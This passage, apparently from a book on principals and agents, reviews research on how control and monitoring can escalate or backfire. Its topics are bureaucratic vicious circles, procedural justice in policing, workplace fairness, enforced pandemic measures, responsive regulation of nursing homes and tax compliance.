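The researchers saw the stricter rules, the workers' withdrawal and the strike. Gouldner inferred that each caused the next, and that poor work then led to more control. Burawoy points out that the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the indulgency pattern. Around the time of Old Doug's death, the company also began to install $1.5 million worth of new machinery, which sped up the work and gave workers less control over it. Competition had increased since the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Under these conditions,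 Old Doug might also have become stricter had he lived.

The rules did not take hold everywhere in the plant, as miners successfully resisted one against absenteeism. Gouldner credited their solidarity and their belief that men in a dangerous job had a right to resist. Burawoy adds that their work was unpredictable and that the company apparently paid them by group output. A manager who cannot enforce the first rule may have to give up before it leads to more control.

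### French clerks and machine repairers

In the 1950s Crozier studied two French state organizations, a large clerical office in Paris and the factories of the national tobacco monopoly. Rules specified each clerk's tasks and their order. In both organizations, promotion between the main grades depended on competitive examinations, and seniority settled most other career questions. Supervisors could therefore do little to help or harm their subordinates, so subordinates had little reason to please them.

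Somebody still had to decide the cases that the rules did not cover. If local supervisors decided them, their staff would again depend on their favour. These decisions therefore moved up to people whom the staff could not pressure. Those people had no first-hand knowledge of the problem, while the supervisors who did had no power to act.

The rules in the tobacco factories could not prevent machines from breaking down. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair them, and they kept that knowledge to themselves. No manuals or blueprints were available in the plants. Operators and supervisors therefore depended on the maintenance workers, who had no formal authority over them.

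From this Crozier inferred that strict rules strengthen anyone who controls what remains uncertain. When almost everything else is predictable, a breakdown matters more, and so does the person who can end it. Other employees object to this unofficial power, and the remedy they can agree on is to regulate more of the work. His loop is:

impersonal rules and central decisions → a few people gain power from what is still uncertain → other groups object, and the work suffers → more impersonal rules and central decisions

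In Gouldner's plant, managers wanted the rules and workers used them to do less. In Crozier's organizations, the staff also wanted rules, because rules protected them from their superiors and from one another. They could also use the rules against management by following every one to the letter, which slowed work so much that French civil servants did it as a form of strike. Management evidently relied on staff to do more than the rules required.

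Crozier's loop can operate even if nobody feels insulted or loses interest in the work. He criticized earlier sociologists for treating employees as if they only reacted emotionally. In a passage quoted in AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, he says that a worker has a head as well as hands and a heart, and is free to play his own game.

In Crozier's interviews, members of the same group gave very similar answers, even when some privately disagreed. This is reasonable evidence of pressure within groups, but not of the whole sequence. He also attributed some of what he saw to a French dislike of depending on a superior face to face, so the loop may be weaker in other countries.

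### What supervisors learn from monitoring

These three accounts mostly concern the people under control. In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland studied supervisors instead. Each participant supervised two workers, and the experiment was set up so that they checked one far more often than the other. Both workers appeared to produce the same amount. When the participants could later decide whom to check, they mostly chose the worker they had checked more often, and they trusted the other one more.

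The supervisors had some reason for this, since the seldom-checked worker had done well with little supervision, while the other might have worked only because of the checks. But because they kept checking him, they would not find out whether he would work without the checks. Arie Kruglanski reached a similar conclusion in a 1970 follow-up on how supervisors judge whether workers are trustworthy. Pessimistic principals in the control game face the same problem.

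Later experiments showed that observers can also make the opposite mistake. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports four studies in which one player could entrust money to another over several rounds and sometimes monitor what the other did with it. Players behaved well when they knew in advance that they would be monitored, and exploited their partners when they knew they would not be. But the partners took the good behaviour as a sign of trustworthiness, so they trusted these players too much when monitoring was no longer possible.

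Strickland's supervisors could compare the worker with one who was monitored less, which may have made them think about the effect of the checks. In both cases, supervisors could learn little from good behaviour under monitoring about what the person would do without it. Supervisors who ignore this will trust too easily, which would weaken the loop in which control leads to more control, while those who account for it may keep monitoring indefinitely.

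### When control settles and when it escalates

A simple model shows why some loops might stop growing and others might not. It is an illustration with invented numbers:

voluntary effort = e0 − a·c

next level of control = b·(target − effort)

Here c is the current level of control and e0 is the effort an agent gives without any control. Each unit of control lowers effort by a, and the principal adds b units of control for each unit of effort lost. One more unit of control therefore leads the principal to add a·b units in the next round. If a·b is below 1, each addition is smaller than the one before and control settles. If it is above 1, the additions grow and control escalates.

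Suppose the target is 100 units of effort, the agent gives 90 when uncontrolled, and a is 0.5. A calm principal adds one unit of control for each missing unit of effort, so a·b is 0.5. An alarmed principal adds three, so a·b is 1.5.

| Round | Calm principal: control | Effort | Alarmed principal: control | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 85 | 30 | 75 |
| 3 | 15 | 82.5 | 75 | 52.5 |
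| 4 | 17.5 | 81.3 | 142.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 80.6 | 243.8 | 0 |

The calm principal's control approaches a final level:

b·(target − e0) / (1 − a·b) = 10 / 0.5 = 20

Effort approaches 80, so her shortfall doubles. The alarmed principal has the same agent, but after she increases control four times, he gives nothing voluntarily. Her control then stops growing at 300, because effort cannot fall below zero. A principal who had accepted an effort of 90 would not have started either loop.

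The model leaves out the disciplining effect. If each unit of control also forces the agent to supply 0.8 units of effort, total effort rises by 0.3 and the shortfall shrinks. The loop therefore generally requires control to backfire, which it seldom did on average in repetitions of the control game. The loop can also occur without backfiring when a principal responds to a failure that control can't correct. For example, a homeowner who keeps finding peeling paint may count the painter's walls more and more carefully, although counting doesn't show whether he sanded them.

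### Case studies and stable bureaucracies

Merton, Gouldner and Crozier did not compare their organizations with similar ones that had less control. Sociologists may also be more likely to study and write about organizations with obvious problems. According to a survey cited by Adler and Borys, over 74 percent of American employees worked in establishments with written job descriptions and 80 percent in ones with rules and procedures manuals. If rules usually led to runaway control, people should complain about it much more often.

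Michael Masuch brought the accounts together in *Vicious Circles in Organizations* (1985). He treated vicious circles as feedback loops that can connect with one another, and argued that people stay in them because they do not see how their own corrections add to the problem. An organization caught in a loop may collapse, but it can also settle into lasting poor performance. Masuch's article builds a theory on earlier cases and does not test them. *Dynamic stability*, a later case study of a design firm by Lalaounis and Nayak, also describes a vicious cycle that became stable, with defensive behaviour by both staff and senior managers.

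Steady levels of control and effort are weak evidence against a loop. They occur in organizations that never had one, but also in those where the loop has settled or has used up all voluntary effort. Observers can tell these cases apart only if control changes.

Few researchers have tested the idea with numbers. In 1998, Martin Schulz tested it using records of an American university's written rules. He found that the more rules the university had, the more slowly it added new ones. This is evidence against the idea that rules lead to more rules, and suggests that each rule deals with a problem and leaves fewer to regulate. However, a university can make its existing rules stricter without adding any, and Schulz did not measure how hard people worked.

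In 2010, Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer compared countries and found that governments regulated more where people trusted one another less. Citizens in those countries also wanted more regulation, even if they considered their government corrupt. The economists' model describes a vicious circle in which distrust creates demand for regulation, and regulation discourages people from learning to cooperate. But the evidence linking trust and regulation is correlational, and a history of dishonest business could explain both the distrust and the regulation.

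Most experiments have tested only one half of the loop, either how agents react to control or when principals choose it. A stronger test would randomly change the level of control in many organizations, then record both effort and the managers' next decision about control.

### Ways out of the loop

In Crozier's account, a bureaucracy changes mainly through crises. People at the bottom cannot adjust the rules and people at the top learn about problems late, so problems go uncorrected until they are serious. A reformer then imposes a change on the whole organization at once. This can correct old mistakes, but it often removes local exceptions and centralizes decisions further, so the next loop may start with more control.

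Other organizations limit the damage without a crisis. Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public development agency, described a similar loop in which specialists became narrower and the agency responded with more specialization. As Crozier recounts, Selznick found that the agency kept this loop in check by giving opponents a share in its decisions and by spreading a common ideology that secured a minimum of loyalty among the staff.

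The safety rules in the gypsum plant caused little trouble. Managers and workers had agreed on them together, much as workers help to shape enabling rules. Burawoy doubts that managers and workers could set rules for the whole job this way, because both want to avoid accidents but disagree about how much work a day's pay should buy.

A principal can also change her own reaction. In the model, the alarmed principal could stop the escalation by adding less than two units of control for each missing unit of effort, even if the agent stayed as averse to control. She would do better still to find out what he does when left alone, which requires results from work he believes nobody is checking, such as those the American fund-raising company obtained by hiding some of its call-backs. An opportunist who knows about the test will behave well until it ends, but an honest agent who discovers a secret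 test may trust her less.

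## Police encounters and the fairness of procedure

Unlike the managers in the gypsum plant, who agreed on safety rules with their workers, many principals cannot negotiate or relax their rules. A police officer who stops a speeding driver has to check the driver's licence and may have to issue a fine, even if the driver objects. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people accept such control, and go on obeying the law afterwards, if they think the officials treated them fairly. Researchers call this perceived fairness procedural justice. It concerns how authorities make decisions and treat people, rather than what they decide.

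### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler's model is a chain:

fair treatment → legitimacy → a sense of duty to obey → voluntary compliance

*Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists four elements of a fair encounter:

- Voice: the officer lets the driver give her side of the story before he decides.
- Neutrality: he applies the same rule to everyone and explains his reasoning.
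- Respect: he is polite and treats her with dignity.
- Trustworthy motives: he is honest with her and shows that he means well, for instance that he stopped her for the sake of safety.

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed. A driver who sees the police this way keeps to the speed limit even on an empty road at night, when fear of a fine alone would not prevent speeding. Fair treatment is supposed to strengthen this belief and so affect behaviour that nobody is checking, which is also the behaviour that crowding out worsens.

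Psychologists disagree about why manner matters so much. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker thought that people like fair procedures because they expect better outcomes from them. Tyler and Allan Lind argued that people take fair treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the group, which matters to them even when they lose. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some people speak only after the decision, when it was too late to influence it. These people still judged the decision fairer than did people who had no chance to speak, as Tyler and Lind's theory predicts.

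Tyler's best-known evidence comes from Chicago, where he interviewed 1,575 residents about the police, the courts and their own behaviour. He interviewed about half of them again a year later. Residents who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. Perceived legitimacy predicted reported compliance better than the perceived risk of getting caught.

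### Arrests in Milwaukee

Men arrested for hitting their partners are a harder test than speeding drivers, who are mostly law-abiding and have little at stake. In the 1980s many American states required the police to make arrests in such cases, partly because an experiment in Minneapolis had found that arrest reduced repeat violence. Later experiments gave mixed results. According to Sherman and Harris (2015), they showed that arrest reduced repeat offending among suspects with jobs but doubled it among the unemployed.

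Paternoster, Bachman and colleagues (1997), in *Do Fair Procedures Matter?*, suspected that researchers had paid too much attention to whether the police made an arrest and too little to how they made it. They reanalyzed data on minor domestic assaults that Milwaukee police handled in 1987 and 1988. According to the dataset's description, *Effect of Procedural Justice in Spouse Assault in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, 1987-1989*, each suspect was randomly assigned to receive a warning, an arrest with about three hours in custody, or an arrest with longer custody. The outcome was the number of further assaults reported to a domestic violence hotline.

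Arrested suspects who thought the police had treated them fairly committed significantly fewer assaults afterwards than arrested suspects who thought they had been treated unfairly. Their assault rate was as low as that of suspects who received only a warning. Paternoster and colleagues found the same pattern whatever the suspects' personal characteristics, and concluded that fair treatment can suppress violence even when the outcome is unwelcome.

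Only the arrests were randomly assigned, not how fairly the police treated each man. A man who is calm and sober when the police arrive is likely to be treated more politely, and he may also be less likely to hit someone again.

### Does fairness cause compliance?

Daniel Nagin, one of the researchers in the call-centre study, and Cody Telep made this objection to the whole literature in 2017. They accepted that people who see the police as fair tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to obey the law. But law-abiding people have more pleasant dealings with the police, and people who grow up trusting authority may both judge officers favourably and obey the law. Nagin and Telep also distinguished how people perceive the police from how officers treat them. Even if seeing the police as fair did make people obey the law, a police force would still have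 to show that it can create that perception by changing what officers do.

An invented example shows how large the effect of such selection could be. Suppose the police arrest 50 calm men, who will commit an average of 0.2 further assaults each, and 50 hot-tempered men, who will commit an average of 0.6. Officers treat 40 of the calm men fairly but only 10 of the hot-tempered ones, and this treatment has no effect on how many assaults any of the men commit.

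| Treatment | Calm men | Hot-tempered men | Further assaults per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Unfair | 10 | 40 | 0.52 |

The men who received unfair treatment go on to commit almost twice as many assaults. Researchers can use statistical controls to remove such a difference only if they have recorded the traits that cause it, and a trait like temper is hard to record.

Tyler replied that Nagin and Telep had judged too quickly, since experiments and studies in other settings, including workplaces, supported the same conclusion as the police surveys. Supporters of procedural justice also say that officers should be fair whether or not it prevents crime, which Nagin and Telep did not dispute. Neither reply shows that changing what officers do changes whether people obey. Researchers need to assign the treatment at random to show that.

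### Two roadside trials

Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues ran such a trial in Queensland, Australia, where police regularly stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. An ordinary test takes about 20 seconds and involves little conversation. At 30 of 60 roadside operations, chosen at random, officers followed a script that covered the four elements and took about a minute and a half. They explained that drivers were stopped at random, mentioned the people killed on the state's roads, asked drivers what the police should prioritize, and thanked them.

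Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely as the others to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They also said they were slightly more satisfied and slightly more inclined to comply with the police. These answers came from a questionnaire that only about 13 percent of drivers returned, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone drank less before driving.

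Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried something similar in Scotland during the road safety campaign of winter 2013–14. They matched traffic police units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair. Officers in the chosen units were to include a set of key messages in every vehicle stop and give the driver a leaflet. Contrary to the trial's aim, drivers stopped by these units were less satisfied with how the officers treated them, and trusted those officers less, than drivers stopped by the other units. Their general view of the police did not change. Of about 12,400 drivers who received a questionnaire, 816 returned it.

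One likely reason is that the Queensland script replaced near-silence, whereas Scottish officers already talked to the drivers they stopped, and a compulsory list of messages may have made them sound less sincere. When the researchers later interviewed the officers, they complained that nobody had explained the trial properly and that their organization treated them unfairly. The script was a form of control over the officers, who were agents too, and drivers may have noticed if the officers resented it.

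### Training officers for high-crime streets

The Scottish officers had little preparation. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested much more intensive training in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They chose 40 hot spots in each city, each a single high-crime residential block, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of patrol. They also matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training in procedural justice, including role play. The other officers had half a day of training on hot-spot policing. The patrols lasted nine months.

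Observers who did not know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts. Trained officers gave people more of a say, were more neutral and showed more respect. Disrespect was rare among them, with an average score of 0.04 per interaction compared with 0.25 for the other officers. Trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. These results are good evidence that a police force can change how its officers behave, which had been one of Nagin and Telep's doubts.

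The next link in the chain did not hold. The researchers surveyed residents before and after, on a four-point scale of agreement.

| Statement about the police | Change where trained officers patrolled | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| They treat people fairly | +0.00 | −0.02 |
| They are legitimate (on this block) | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| They are legitimate (in the city) | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| They harass or mistreat people here | −0.06 | +0.08 |
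| They use more force than necessary here | −0.11 | +0.01 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant, and both were small on a four-point scale. Residents noticed slightly less harassment and violence but did not come to see the police as fairer or more legitimate.

Recorded crime was nevertheless 14 percent lower, relative to the other hot spots, while the patrols lasted. Some of this difference could be an artefact of recording, because trained officers made fewer arrests and an arrest normally produces a crime record. However, Weisburd and colleagues point out that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group arrested many people. Calls from residents, which do not depend on arrests, fell by 9 percent, but this fall and the 10 percent difference in recorded crime after the patrols ended could both be due to chance.

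If crime really fell, it probably was not because people saw the police as more legitimate, and the researchers say their findings do not support Tyler's model as a whole. Supporters of the model could point out that half or more of the policing in Tucson, and nearly half in Cambridge, came from ordinary patrols whose officers had not received the training, and that many residents may never have spoken to a trained officer. The comparison also mixes the effects of training and instructions, since trained officers were told to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others were told to focus only on crime.

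*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports the combined results of 40 evaluations of police programmes with at least one element of procedural justice. The odds that people complied or cooperated were 1.62 times as high with the programmes. If half of people would have done so without a programme, about 62 percent would with one. The corresponding figure for legitimacy was 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and could be due to chance. This does not show that the programmes have no effect on legitimacy.

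*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* describes an experiment in St. Louis County, Missouri, that is harder to reconcile with the model. Extra patrols reduced calls to the police by 5 percent. Residents of the patrolled areas at first trusted the police less and thought them less fair, but in the long run they were more likely to cooperate with the police than residents of the comparison areas. People may tolerate a lot of intrusive policing if their street becomes quieter.

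### Explaining bad news to employees

Employers are easier to study than the police because they deal with the same people every day and can often measure what those people do. In a 1990 study, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg followed three factories of an American manufacturer that had lost contracts. Two of them cut everyone's pay by 15 percent for ten weeks. At one, the company president spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut with charts, answering questions and expressing regret. At the other, a manager announced the cut in 15 minutes and gave hardly any reasons.

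Greenberg estimated theft from the tools and supplies that went missing. Before the pay cut, it was about 3 percent at each factory. It rose to more than 8 percent where the explanation for the cut was poor, rose much less where it was good, and fell back in both places when normal pay returned. The same loss caused much less retaliation when it came with reasons and some consideration, as Tyler would expect, though a pay cut is not strictly a form of control.

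With only one factory in each condition, any local difference between the factories could have contributed to the result. Greenberg therefore tested the idea again with individual students. He promised them five dollars but then offered three, left them alone with a pile of money, and told them to take what they were owed. Students took less if he had given a good reason for the lower pay, and less if he had shown that he was sorry. This experiment is stronger evidence of causation, although the sums were tiny.

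Greenberg also studied a rule that restricted people directly, a ban on smoking at work. In 1994 he reported how 732 clerical workers reacted to its announcement, which gave either thorough or meagre reasons and showed either much or little concern for the people affected. Heavy smokers liked the ban least, but their acceptance also rose the most when they heard thorough reasons from someone who seemed to care. Non-smokers accepted it however they heard about it. Greenberg measured acceptance straight after the announcement, so we do not know how many people later broke the ban.

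In 2005, Tyler and Steven Blader studied ordinary rule-following at work with a survey of 540 employees of a financial company and another of 4,430 American workers. They compared the influence of expected rewards and punishments with that of employees' own values, meaning their belief that management was legitimate and that its values matched theirs. Employees' values explained more of the differences in rule-following, and employees who considered their workplace fair were more likely to hold such values. But these are correlations, based largely on what people said about themselves, and Nagin and Telep's objection applies to them in full. Conscientiousness, for example, may lead an employee to follow the rules, think well of her managers and get on with them.

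### What makes a minimum legitimate

Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic's *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) returns to the control game to study the question. In their model, an agent feels guilty if he gives a principal less than she expects. If she imposes a minimum, she shows that she expects little, so he can give little without feeling guilty.

If this is right, the hidden costs of control should be lower when control has some other obvious purpose. Schnedler and Vadovic considered two such cases. In one, the minimum was not aimed at a particular agent. In the other, it stopped the agent from taking points that already belonged to the principal. Similarly, few painters would mind if a homeowner locked away her jewellery before they arrived, but many would mind if she locked up the brushes. As predicted, the hidden costs were lower in both cases.

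Legitimacy in this experiment came entirely from the control's purpose and whom it covered, since nobody was polite, gave reasons or listened. This differs from legitimacy in Tyler's sense, which people attribute to an authority rather than to a single decision. But the experiment has an advantage over the surveys because the researchers varied the purpose themselves, so the agents who faced a legitimate minimum were not simply nicer people.

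The finding is mildly encouraging for an employer, who can apply a check to everyone or limit it to her own property even if she isn't especially charming. But Sliwka's conformists might react badly to a rule that covers the whole staff.

### Voluntary and enforced measures in Germany

The government falls between the stranger in a laboratory and the officer at the roadside, and most people judge it from a distance. For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2020), Schmelz asked 4,799 Germans in the spring of 2020 how far they would agree to take five measures against the pandemic. They answered once assuming the government strongly recommended the measure, and once assuming it made the measure compulsory and checked compliance.

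Enforcement lowered average agreement with vaccination, limits on contacts and a contact-tracing app, and made no difference to agreement with masks and limits on travel. The app provoked the strongest reaction. About 36 percent of respondents fully agreed to use it if it was voluntary and 18 percent if it was compulsory, while the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent.

These answers concern attitudes. Schmelz did not ask whether people would obey, because someone may comply with a mandate he detests. Her figures therefore show how much enforcement might reduce goodwill, which matters most where the state cannot check compliance, but they do not show that fewer people would have worn masks or stayed at home. Behaviour gives some support to the answers about voluntary measures. Six weeks after the app appeared, people had downloaded it to about 37 percent of the phones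 that could run it.

For all five measures, enforcement reduced agreement more among people who trusted the government less. Researchers have made similar claims about trust in tax authorities. But people who trusted their fellow citizens were more averse to enforcement, perhaps because they thought it unnecessary or took it as an insult. And people who had grown up in communist East Germany were less averse to it, although hardly anyone would call that state's procedures fair. They may have been used to control, so it seems that a population can tolerate control without thinking it fair.

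Trust may make people accept enforcement, or trusting people may accept it for other reasons. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, could help separate these explanations because they surveyed the same 2,653 people in spring and autumn. If trust matters, a person whose trust falls should become less willing to accept compulsory vaccination. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same, such as upbringing and temperament.

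The effect remained, but it was less than a third of the size found by comparing different people at one time. So perhaps more than two thirds of the usual correlation between trust and acceptance reflects stable differences between people. That share may be too high, because questionnaires measure changes in trust less accurately than its level, which makes the effect of a change look smaller. But a bad experience in those six months could have damaged both trust and acceptance, which would make the effect look larger. Trust also affected agreement with voluntary vaccination, about half as strongly, so only part of the remaining effect has to do with control.

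Falling trust cannot explain the main change between the two surveys either, which was a drop in full agreement with compulsory vaccination from 44 to 28 percent while infections were rising. Average trust stayed high, and people were as willing as before to be vaccinated voluntarily.

A third survey round in May 2021 suggests that timing also mattered. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, found that only 3.3 percent of their panel opposed voluntary vaccination in all three rounds, while 16.5 percent opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three quarters of those consistently opposed to compulsion had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one round. An early mandate might have turned some of them into firm opponents. By late July, a mandate would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the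 unvaccinated, because nearly three quarters of adults had had a dose, including most of those whose willingness a mandate could have reduced.

In April 2022 the survey covered climate policy, and enforcement lowered agreement about one and a half times as much as it had for the pandemic measures. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, report that 63 percent of respondents agreed to limit their living rooms to 21°C voluntarily, but only 25 percent agreed if the limit was compulsory. Trust in public institutions made a modest difference at best. People objected much less if they believed that a measure worked or did not see it as a restriction of their freedom, and those who were convinced that masks work agreed more when masks were compulsory. Schmelz and Bowles warn that here too the causation may be reversed, since people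 who like driving have a motive to believe that banning cars from cities is useless.

They also tested whether presenting the mandates differently would change people's reactions. One version stressed that the state would punish free-riders, which should reassure people who are willing to do their share if others do. Another presented a smaller carbon footprint as a moral duty that everyone shares. Neither noticeably changed how much people minded being forced. As in the experiment with pandemic messages, a few lines of text are a weak treatment, but most governments provide about that much when they announce a new rule.

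## Nursing homes, tax offices and graduated enforcement

Schmelz's respondents considered a recommendation and a mandate as alternatives, but a regulator who deals with firms or taxpayers one at a time can use both. She can ask everyone to comply first and compel only those who refuse, which might discipline the unwilling without offending the rest. Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed this idea into a general strategy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

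### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's possible responses in a pyramid, with the gentlest at the bottom. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes how they escalate from explaining a rule to taking away a licence. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties residents into their wheelchairs because it has too few staff. Her options might be:

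1. Persuasion: she explains the harm that restraint does and agrees a date by which the home will stop.
2. Warning letter: if the home misses the date, she writes that penalties will follow.
3. Civil penalty: the regulator fines the owner.
4. Criminal penalty: the regulator has the owner prosecuted.
5. Licence suspension: the home has to stop operating for a time.
6. Licence revocation: the home closes for good.

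The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. The inspector moves up a level when the current one has failed and comes back down once the home cooperates.

### Why start with cooperation

Part of the argument comes from game theory. In the 1980s the American political scientist John Scholz described inspection as a repeated game. A flexible inspector overlooks trivial faults and allows time for repairs, while a strict one applies every rule to the letter. The table below uses invented numbers, with the firm's payoff first in each cell and the inspector's second.

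| | Inspector is flexible | Inspector is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two meet only once, the firm gains a point by evading, whatever the inspector does, and the inspector gains a point by being strict, whatever the firm does. They end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each.

Now suppose that they may meet again, and that the inspector plays tit for tat. She is flexible on the first visit and afterwards treats the firm as it treated her the time before. A firm that evades once gains 1 point now. On the next visit she is strict, so the firm gets 0 instead of 3 if it goes back to complying. If q is the probability of another visit, evading pays only if

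1 > 3q

The firm therefore does better by complying when q is above one third. A firm that plans to evade forever faces the same threshold, because it loses 2 points on every later visit. If the inspector had started strictly, a firm that copied her behaviour would have evaded, and both would have stayed at 1.

Scholz assumed that firms care only about their payoffs. John Braithwaite pointed out in 1990 that he and Scholz had reached much the same policy from opposite assumptions about human motives. Braithwaite thought that many managers want to obey the law for its own sake and that threatening them first would waste their goodwill. The policy suits a mixed population of agents because a regulator does not have to know in advance who is an opportunist and can find out when someone ignores her first request.

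### Why the top has to be severe

A firm can ignore polite requests if nothing worse ever follows. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that firms are motivated to solve problems at the lowest level of enforcement because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. But a severe sanction is not much use by itself. Closing a nursing home over one missing care plan would turn frail people out of their beds, so the owner knows the regulator will not do it. The middle steps make the threat believable because each is only slightly harsher than the one that has just failed.

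Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment supports part of this design, since agents returned the most money to principals who could have threatened a fine and did not. A regulator who has strong powers but begins with persuasion shows similar restraint, although she can still use those powers later, while the principals gave up the fine altogether.

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory also implies that regulators need hardly ever use the harshest sanction, and that making it harsher should push more cases down to the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) later argued that this claim is false in some important contexts if the harshest sanction is violent.

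### Inspecting nursing homes

John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai, Valerie Braithwaite and their colleagues studied nursing homes partly because frail residents have so little power. In the late 1980s the Australian government began to inspect homes against 31 broad standards for results such as residents' privacy and comfort. Small teams, usually including a nurse, watched the care and talked to residents and staff. They then discussed their findings with the manager, who had to plan how to correct any faults.

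The researchers interviewed the directors of 410 homes and used the teams' ratings to measure compliance. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that independent raters agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.96, and that the official ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the homes' own assessments. This agreement is much stronger than in most research on regulation, but it shows only that people applied the standards consistently, not that the standards captured good care.

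With these ratings the researchers could test the standard theory of deterrence, in which a director weighs the cost of complying against an expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × severity of punishment

If directors reason this way, all three factors should predict compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found only partial support for the chance of detection and none for the other two factors. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) followed the homes over time in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* and again found partial support for detection.

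Detection may matter even without punishment, either because directors are embarrassed when a team of fellow professionals finds neglect or because the visit itself leads to repairs. But the regulator had a narrow range of sanctions, so even directors who thought punishment likely may not have expected it to hurt much. The study therefore provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to a severe and credible penalty.

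The inspectors' manner also seemed to matter. Compliance improved in homes whose inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect, and fell where inspectors treated managers as bad people. Homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors came in between. Respectful disapproval worked best where the home and the inspection team depended on each other, and had no effect where they did not. If these differences are causal, harsh inspectors provoked resistance, and lenient ones achieved less improvement than they could have.

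The link between inspectors' trust and nursing homes' compliance may not be causal. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that compliance improved more where inspectors trusted the home, but also that inspectors were more likely to distrust homes at risk of slipping into poor care. Inspectors could therefore distrust a home because it is about to deteriorate, which would make their distrust look like the cause of its decline. The researchers acknowledge in their book that they could not run randomized trials of regulatory methods.

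The book also describes enforcement that existed mostly on paper. Inspectors in a large American city visited a home with rats and almost no proper care. In an earlier round of enforcement, the regulator had required the home to set goals for each resident, and staff had written goals such as smoking in the room on only three days a week. The inspectors thought the home should probably close. The law provided a severe sanction, but they did little because a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time over another case and they dreaded going through that again. Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, a term borrowed from Merton, because everyone followed the procedure without pursuing its purpose.

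### Postures towards a tax office

Valerie Braithwaite noticed that nursing-home managers differed in how close they wanted to be to the regulator, and that this was separate from whether they obeyed. She named five motivational postures and later applied them to taxpayers.

| Posture | What a taxpayer in this posture thinks |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Paying tax is right, and I should do it willingly |
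| Capitulation | The tax office is in charge, and it will leave me alone if I do as it asks |
| Resistance | The tax office is looking for people to catch, and we should stand up to it |
| Disengagement | I don't care what the tax office wants, and it can't do much to me |
| Game-playing | Tax law is a set of rules to get around |

Opportunists and reciprocators are types of people, but one taxpayer can hold several postures and change them after a letter or an audit. A resistant taxpayer may complain but still pay in full. He cares how officials behave, so a fair hearing might win him over. A fair hearing is less likely to sway someone who is disengaged or playing games, because he no longer cares what the tax office thinks of him.

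Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, combined the postures with the pyramid. She argued that a legitimate tax office, one that takes the democratic will seriously, gets most taxpayers to comply through persuasion and education, provided they know it could use force. Her claim resembles Tyler's model of legitimacy and is open to the same doubt about what causes what.

### Power and trust

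In 2008, the psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl put both motives into one model, which they called the slippery slope. In their model, people pay tax either because the authority has the power to catch evaders (enforced compliance) or because they trust it to act fairly and for the common good (voluntary compliance). Either strong power or strong trust can keep payment high. If both are weak, people pay as little as they can.

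A tax office's power and taxpayers' trust in it can support each other. An office that catches large evaders gains trust because it reassures honest taxpayers that they are not being exploited. Citizens who trust the office strengthen it by giving it information about evaders. Power and trust can also undermine each other. Frequent audits of honest people reduce trust by suggesting that the office suspects everybody, which is Frey's crowding-out effect. Kirchler and his colleagues thought that this damage leads to a climate of "cops and robbers", in which taxpayers hide and officials pursue them. Trust can also weaken power if an office with a good reputation stops checking and evaders notice.

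In a 2019 study, Larissa Batrancea and a large international team tested the model in 44 countries. More than 14,500 people read about an imaginary country whose tax authority was either trustworthy or not, and either powerful or weak, and said how they would behave there. Both trust and power increased the tax people intended to pay. Voluntary compliance was highest when the authority was trustworthy, and enforced compliance was highest when it was powerful.

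Power added less where trust was already high. That could be mild crowding out, but it could also mean there was little evasion left to deter. In either case, power did not backfire on average.

The consistency across so many countries is impressive, but the answers were hypothetical. Part of the result is also nearly true by definition. People who have just read that an authority catches evaders will naturally say they would pay because they had to.

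### Letters from the tax office

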